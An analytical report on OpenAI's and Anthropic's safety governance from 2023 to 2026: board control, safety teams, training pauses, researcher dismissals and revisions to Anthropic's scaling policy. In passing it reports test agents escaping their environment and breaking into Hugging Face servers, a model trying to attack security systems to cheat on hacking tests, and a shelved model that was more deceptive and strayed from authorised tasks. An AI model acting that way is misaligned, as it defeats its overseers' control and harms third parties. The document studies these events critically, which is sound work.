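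The weak point is enforcement, because most of the Foundation's directors can also be directors of the company. Within a year of the restructuring, at least two must serve only on the Foundation's board, including the chair of the safety committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. If the company's board put profit before safety, the Foundation directors with the power to remove it could be mostly the same people. California requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. The training may clarify those duties, but not sway directors who have already taken a side. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business.

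More separate directors would help, but the staff and Microsoft could still defeat the board, as they did in 2023 after it dismissed Altman. Most of the directors who dismissed him had no job at OpenAI and no shares in it. The restructuring reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft only a little. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of it from Microsoft's Azure, according to Fortune (2025).

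OpenAI also reworded the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and the latest version dropped the word "safely" (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). This is rather weak evidence of an eroding safety mission, though critics made much of it, because the Charter's one-sentence mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, did not contain the word in 2018 either. While the word was being dropped, the two states were also writing detailed safety duties into documents with more legal force than the tax filings.

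### OpenAI's case for raising money

Altman testified in 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, agreed, telling the court that "If there's no funding, there is no big computer" (*Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*).

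The argument is that a laboratory can make AGI safe only if it is among the leaders, that leading requires computers costing billions of dollars, and that donors will not pay for them. The claim about donors is convincing, since they had pledged $1 billion in 2015 and Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion by 2023.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had to be among the leaders. OpenAI promised in its Charter to treat its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. Campbell testified that large amounts of computing power were necessary for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". A smaller OpenAI could have tested other companies' models or published safety methods for them to use. But it would have had less influence over how the leaders behaved, and safety research on the most advanced models would have depended on their owners' permission.

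Musk's lawsuit did not settle the question. OpenAI said it had never promised to remain a nonprofit, and Altman testified that Musk himself had sought a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

Even if OpenAI needed investors, that doesn't justify everything it did once it had them. It didn't need capital from the employees whose shares it threatened to take back. More money should also have made it easier to give the Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023, although the company needed the same chips to serve paying customers.

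### Decisions that had a price

OpenAI sometimes delayed releases, citing safety. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after what it described as six months of work to make the model safer. In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of a model that anyone could download, saying it needed more safety tests, and OpenAI released it in August. Neither delay is strong evidence that OpenAI sacrificed commercial gain for safety, because the months spent on GPT-4 also made it a better product and the downloadable model was going to be free. Keeping the nonprofit in control in 2025 may have been a larger sacrifice, since investors would probably have preferred the first plan, but OpenAI did so under pressure from two attorneys general.

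On the other side, the early release of GPT-4 in India shows that a safety review did not always come before a launch, though Microsoft was responsible for that deployment and the risk was small. The refusals to give the team computing power are stronger evidence, because OpenAI had chosen the 20 per cent figure itself and had called the problem critical to humanity's future. Each time the team asked for chips, managers had to weigh safety research against other uses, and they repeatedly chose the other uses.

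## OpenAI since the restructuring

OpenAI's actions in the year after October 2025 are mixed evidence on whether its safety mission has been eroding steadily. It closed one safety team, reportedly broke up another and dismissed three safety researchers. But it also halted its largest training run, shelved a model that had failed its safety tests and put off a stock market listing. These look like larger sacrifices than any it had made before.

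Most of this followed an incident in July 2026, after which OpenAI's safety decisions came under much closer scrutiny. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Anthropic and Meta also disclosed security incidents, and American lawmakers stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

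### Two safety teams

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026). The team was meant to keep the company's work in line with its mission. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist and left in July. The closure is weak evidence of erosion because the team is not known to have changed any launch, so closing it may have made little difference.

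The more important team was Preparedness, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, and that the company described this as streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that neither OpenAI nor the Financial Times disputes that senior staff in existing teams now each handle one subject, such as biological or cyber risk. OpenAI says these staff all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

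The dispute is partly about whether several specialists with the same boss are a team. This matters most for dangers that span more than one subject. A model might fall just short of the danger level in each of hacking and improving other AI systems, but be dangerous because it can do both. Someone has to put those findings together, and a team that works only on catastrophic risk seems more likely to do it than specialists in separate departments. But a specialist who sits with the engineers may hear about a problem sooner.

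### Models held back

On 7 August, about a week after the reported break-up, OpenAI announced that its testing could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a model at the critical level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

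OpenAI confirmed the extent of the slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place.

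OpenAI wrote of the pause's "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring system added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It had no assurance that competitors would slow down. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards it had set out, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

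It doesn't follow that OpenAI gives safety more weight than it used to, because the danger had grown too. Suppose a company once delayed a model by a month to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, and now delays another by a month to remove a 1-in-100 chance. The second delay removes ten times as much risk, so the company could care much less about safety and still make the same choice. But a month's delay also costs OpenAI much more in lost sales than it did in 2023. Without knowing how much risk the delay removed and how much it cost in sales, we can conclude that OpenAI will still give up some sales for safety, but not that it gives safety as much weight as before.

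On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, but judged its safeguards good enough for release. One set of OpenAI's tests gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. That is a big improvement, though OpenAI both set the standard and decided that Astra had met it.

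OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it in September because it had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jain said the model fell short of company standards (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

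A deceptive model is a worse product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold this one back. Still, companies often sell products with known faults, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch. The decision also bears on the dispute over the Preparedness team. Johannes Heidecke, who led the Safety Systems team, had announced his departure in July, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. Poor safety results could still stop a launch two months later, so OpenAI's ability to hold back a model did not depend on him or on the old arrangement of teams.

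### The three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had been posting regularly about AI safety in the weeks before, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the information was.

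Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The letter described three rather different cases.

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said elsewhere that OpenAI fired him for the way he communicated with METR. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its rules for such an investigation while it was going on.
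- Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that he had discussed this work with directors and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. The letter says that she asked the IT department to remove the access, which it failed to do, and that she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

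Balesni believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Both sides may be partly right, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help a safety investigation. Achiam, who had left by then, objected that everything depends on what kind of information was involved, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Sharing a trade secret with a competitor would be very different from giving METR a detail it needed for its report.

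OpenAI's later conduct should help settle this. On 12 September Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. If OpenAI keeps that promise and writes down what its staff may tell evaluators, it was probably just enforcing confidentiality. If it cuts back METR's access, the researchers' explanation becomes more likely.

Whatever OpenAI's motive, its remaining staff have a new reason to be careful. Korbak and co-authors wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal a month earlier. An employee who doesn't know which conversations with outside experts are allowed will probably have fewer of them. Outsiders would then learn less about OpenAI's safety problems, just as they did when its exit agreements kept former employees quiet.

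### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson's resignation became public that same week. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, and 爱范儿 credits him with leading the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He argued in an essay in The Atlantic that OpenAI's problem was its culture, which another rule could not fix. He thought the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

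OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), objected that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

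Robinson's complaint about trial and error is that a level of care that used to be good enough no longer is. This could be true even if OpenAI's commitment to safety hasn't eroded. If one launch in ten has a serious fault that testing misses, and such a fault harms a thousand people one year and a hundred thousand a few years later, OpenAI could be equally careful in both years and still do a hundred times as much harm in the later one.

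There is a reasonable case for iterative deployment, because users find faults that testers miss, and it is better to find them in a weak model than in a strong one. But this works only while the failures are small enough to recover from. Slower launches alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the agents escaped during testing. Nuclear-style precautions might have helped, since they would apply inside the laboratory as well as to its products.

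### Where the pressure came from

The Astra slowdown is the clearest case of OpenAI's internal rules working. OpenAI had written the rule years earlier, before anyone knew which model would trigger it, and followed it even though doing so was expensive. The wider pause owed more to the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident, but OpenAI's own post lists the incident as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent. Forkast reports that Altman had also said on 28 July, before the Astra finding, that OpenAI might need to pace development.

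The incident probably also contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. In August OpenAI wrote that it now required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, so a model that failed in September might have passed under June's standards.

OpenAI did not credit its nonprofit foundation or the foundation's Safety and Security Committee with the August pause or the decision that Astra was safe to release. The committee may have been involved privately, but there is no publicly known case of it using its power to stop a release. The year's delays are therefore evidence about the company's management, but they don't show whether the nonprofit can control the company.

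Staff had a more visible influence. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies, 394 of them from OpenAI, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. A spokesperson said that what OpenAI saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policy.

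Elite researchers have this influence because they are scarce. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep them. This is resource dependence again, except that the people who control the scarce resource want more caution. Their influence does not dependably protect safety, however. OpenAI's staff used the same power in 2023 to bring back Altman after the board removed him, and the October dismissals suggest that OpenAI will fire safety researchers it thinks have gone too far.

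OpenAI's decision not to list on the stock market in 2026 is harder to interpret. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports safety as the reason. A listing brings in capital and lets early investors sell, so postponing one can be a large sacrifice. But California was investigating the Hugging Face incident, which made it a bad time to sell shares, so either reason could explain the delay. If OpenAI still did not list once the investigations were over and investors were eager, safety would become the more likely reason.

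### A critic joins the board

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the American government. He can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote at them.

The states had left OpenAI little choice but to appoint someone, because by late October 2026 the foundation needed one more director, besides Zico Kolter, who served only on its own board. But the states did not require it to choose a critic. In July the foundation had added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both came from banking and finance, and it could have chosen someone else with that background.

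In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, but warned that these figures were rough expressions of his beliefs. He also wrote that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

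Giving a critic like Christiano a seat can be formal cooptation, since his presence could reassure people even if the board ignored him. He kept his government post but will take no part there in evaluating any company's models, so the government has lost some of his help with testing. But he sits on a committee that can stop a release. If the committee overruled the company's managers on a launch they badly wanted, cooptation would be a poor description of his role.

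### The campaigners' report card

A year after the restructuring, the *OpenAI Report Card* graded OpenAI's conduct against the states' conditions. It was written by campaigners who had already told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in May 2026 that the board structure "does not have sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". Because they opposed the arrangement, their facts need checking against the conditions themselves.

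The report card's facts about the board are accurate. It counts 11 foundation directors, all of whom except Christiano and Kolter also sit on the company's board. OpenAI listed eight directors in October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Sue Desmond-Hellmann on Foundation board*, and three appointments since then bring the total to 11. The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not the intent.

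The minimum was low because the states required a fixed number of separate directors rather than a share of the board. In October 2025, one of the foundation's eight directors was separate. After Vélez and Vince joined both boards, it was one of ten, and after Christiano arrived, it was two of 11, or 18 per cent. The foundation could appoint nine more shared directors and still comply. This is a good reason to think the conditions are too weak, but OpenAI did not break them.

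The report card is less reliable on safety teams. It says that OpenAI has dissolved four internal safety systems since the restructuring, but OpenAI closed the first two on the list, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the restructuring. It also dates the end of the Preparedness team to just before the Hugging Face incident, while the Financial Times dated it to a few weeks after. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team.

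The states' main conditions require directors to follow the mission in safety decisions, but they don't require OpenAI to keep any particular team. The report card's better point is that the foundation must give the committee enough staff and resources. Another campaign, Not For Private Gain, had questioned in November 2025 whether a few part-time directors could do the committee's job. A committee without its own experts would have to rely on managers to tell it whether their model was dangerous.

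The campaigners also found possible conflicts of interest. About two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which they say Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. The contract isn't a safety decision, so the duty to consider only the mission may not cover it. But a director who owns part of a chip supplier has a personal reason to want OpenAI to keep buying chips, and a long pause in training would reduce its need for them.

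The report card says that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission before profit, and that the year confirmed this. It also suggests that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move. Perhaps it was, but if someone treats shared directors as proof of bad faith and a separate director as publicity, no appointment could count in OpenAI's favour.

### A proposal for shared limits

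On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text.

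Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. If so, companies could stay under the limit while their models became more dangerous.

A company that cared about safety as much as ever but faced growing competitive pressure would want an agreement like this. A company that never expected its competitors to sign might also propose one, because the proposal commits OpenAI to nothing until they do. If the talks fail, OpenAI could still adopt the first limit alone, just as it paused its training in August without waiting for Anthropic.

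## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

When OpenAI slowed its Astra model in August 2026, it was following a type of rule that Anthropic had introduced. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. The company promised to stop training and releasing more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise by the time OpenAI slowed Astra.

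### How the first version worked

Under the policy, if a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was for the models of 2023. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It required stronger barriers to misuse and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic (2026) explains that it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it couldn't yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

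Such a rule works only if the company notices the danger in time, so the first version included a safety margin. Anthropic had to run full tests at least every three months, and whenever its models' "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown fourfold. The tests had to leave a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level, so that a model that only just passed could grow fourfold before the next test and still fall short of that level.

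The promise had one narrow exception, which Williams and Freund quote. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it.

### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic had published nine versions by July 2026. The table shows how four of the main clauses changed.

| Clause | 1.0 (September 2023) | 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) |
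|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause | Pause | Delay only in two defined situations |
| Exception | An extreme emergency | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | None needed |
| Threshold for automated AI research | None | From 2.1, doing an entry-level researcher's job, then dramatic acceleration | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the pace of progress |
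| Regular assessment | Full tests every three months | Full tests every six months | A public risk report every three to six months |

Version 2.0 tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, but it also loosened the testing rules. Anthropic had missed the three-month testing deadline by three days, according to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), and it doubled the interval to six months. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because it couldn't confidently predict one with its methods. This looks more like learning than erosion, because Anthropic admitted its lapses and had a plausible reason for the longer interval. Frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

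The wider exception is harder to defend. Rivals with weaker safeguards are common in a competitive industry, so the exception now covered the situation in which a pause would be most expensive. In its announcement, Anthropic described version 2.0 as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists 11 notable changes in version 2.0, but not the wider exception.

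Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025. Until then, ASL-3 security had to protect against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version no longer required protection against any sophisticated insider, or any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that a biological attack was more likely to come from users getting around its filters than from an employee stealing the weights. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3. The timing could mean that Anthropic couldn't have met the old standard in time, or that it only examined the wording closely once it had to apply it.

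The dates of funding rounds are less informative, because Anthropic raises money so often that almost any date will be close to a round. It published version 1.0 six days before Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion, and version 3.0 twelve days after announcing a $30 billion round.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its own commitments are fairly modest. It will maintain its ASL-3 protections and publish details of its models' capabilities and how it monitors them. Earlier versions had required protection against theft by the most capable states for later models, but the new version made this a recommendation to the industry.

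Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

- **A clear lead:** Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
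- **Careful competitors:** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if a single competitor is close behind and careless. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and raises them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, which it expects to happen often. In that situation it would have paused under the old rule, but would now carry on.

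In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish more. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. Risk reports set out how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are, including some it hasn't released, and why it is going ahead. If its case depends on other companies' models being just as dangerous, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose directors. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk.

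Later revisions strengthened some safeguards and weakened others. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the trust demand an outside review. Under version 3.4, the full risk reports no longer had to be open to all staff with ordinary clearance, only to at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth. But it relies on staff to object if the public version hides too much, and fewer of them can now do so.

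### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has changed its threshold for models that can do AI research more than any other part of the policy. Under version 2.2, if a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

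Anthropic had already published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, so it wasn't avoiding the work. But it had removed a binding requirement just as its models were about to trigger it.

In July, version 3.4 narrowed the remaining threshold. Suppose the easy discoveries run out and progress would halve without AI, but AI tools restore the old pace. AI would then be responsible for half of all progress, but the threshold would not count this as acceleration. Anthropic's reason is that a steady pace is not the runaway self-improvement it wants to detect. This is reasonable, but the promises to delay and the duty to get an outside review both depend on this threshold, so they now apply in fewer cases.

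### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the old promise is an argument with four steps:

1. The danger to society depends on all the leading developers, not on any one of them.
2. If one developer pauses to add safeguards, others may carry on without them.
3. The developers with the weakest safeguards then set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
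4. A lone pause could therefore make the world less safe, so a company shouldn't promise one unconditionally.

The benefit of one company pausing alone depends on the type of danger. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so a pause by the most careful company achieves little. A pause helps more with the danger of losing control of a model, because each company adds its own risk. Suppose three companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this way. The total risk is about 5.9 per cent, and it falls to about 4 per cent if one of them pauses. The pause increases the total risk only if it leads the other two to raise their own risks above about 3 per cent each.

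A company can pause for a while without losing its place, even though competitors would probably carry on. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and still released Astra on 1 September. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A pause of several weeks would use up part of such a lead, and a year's pause would use up all of it. The argument about competitors is therefore strongest against the open-ended pause Anthropic had promised, and weak against a short one.

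It is also doubtful that careless developers would set the pace, because Anthropic is one of the companies setting it now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can pull its competitors towards better safety practices, but accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's example therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. If so, a pause by Anthropic would slow its competitors a little, because they would have less to catch up with. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

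A company that pauses can also continue its safety research at first, since it still has its existing models to study. Over time it would lose customers and probably staff, and its findings might not apply to its competitors' newer systems.

Even if every step is right, the argument doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop the promise, because the exception it had widened in 2024 already covered a careless competitor. Williams and Freund defend the rewrite by arguing that keeping the promise and relying on the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its own model added little risk, even when it added a lot. They think it is better for the company to be honest about limits than to leave in place a commitment it won't follow.

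### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards. Many people took this as binding. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic did not correct them, and that some later complained that Anthropic had made the commitment look firmer than it was. Others maintain that the commitment was firmer than Anthropic now suggests. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, said the biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

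As far as is known, Anthropic never reached a level for which it lacked the required safeguards, so it withdrew the promise without breaking it. That difference matters, but anyone who relied on the promise still lost its protection, like a customer whose insurer cancels a policy as a hurricane approaches.

In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Prospectuses list many unlikely dangers, so the warning isn't a forecast. But it shows how far Anthropic's position had moved. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to pause in that situation, which by October 2026 it was presenting to investors as a risk.

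GovAI's researchers were negative about version 3.0 at first and became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and they valued the new reports. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the extra openness. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals, and that its campaigning for regulation fell short of what its own argument required.

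### What the risk reports reveal

The reports contain information that a company writing only for show would have left out. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapons filters had been off for 11 months, in 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its own verdict from February (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Contractors are easier to identify than the public, which probably reduced the danger. But such filters are among the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic promises to maintain whatever its competitors do, so the lapse shows that even an unconditional commitment can fail for most of a year.

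Anthropic's case for safety in its *Risk Report* (2026) depends much more on its models having no undetected severe misalignment than on its ability to contain such misalignment. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that it hasn't found. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

How much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research is disputed. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made this work much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated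 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

That review was part of a larger study of the question, on which METR worked for 11 weeks with access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. A company can therefore honestly report a figure above or below two, so a threshold of two leaves the decision largely to the company's judgement.

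Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a safety reason, but a company protecting its trade secrets would do the same. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of an earlier review of the misalignment section, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it removed nothing. The policy didn't yet require any outside review, so Anthropic went further than it had to.

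Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also records that in October the company met a roadmap goal almost three months early, by completing an automated system for finding ways around its bioweapons filters. In February it had expressed only moderate confidence in reaching this goal.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. None of its competitors had agreed to slow down in return.

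It is hard to say how much this cost. The share price rose by 15.9 per cent that day, so investors don't seem to have minded, but the rise may also have been due to rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Another of Amodei's proposals gives a better idea of what Anthropic will do alone. He wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of the proposed wait.

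One would expect that gap from a company that cares about safety but fears its competitors. One would also expect such a company to call for a law, as Amodei has, to block the training of models whose safeguards haven't kept up. The law would require every company to do roughly what Anthropic had once promised to do alone.

The other explanations account for less of Anthropic's decision to abandon the promise. Risk reports may be a better way to inform the public, but they can't replace a pause because they don't hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic is right that some of the strongest safeguards are beyond any single company, and it cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that the highest level of security is "currently not possible". But the promise to pause was meant for that situation. A company can always stop training, so Anthropic could have kept the promise, although doing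 so would have been expensive.

Anthropic's safety mission may have eroded, since the company widened the exception in 2024 and removed the research threshold in 2026 as its models approached that threshold. But these changes don't show that it cares less about safety than it did in 2023. Anthropic now says it recognised in 2023 that it might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone, and hoped governments would be helping by the time it needed those safeguards. If so, it may never have been willing to pause alone for as long as the promise implied.

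## Control of Anthropic before and after its stock market listing

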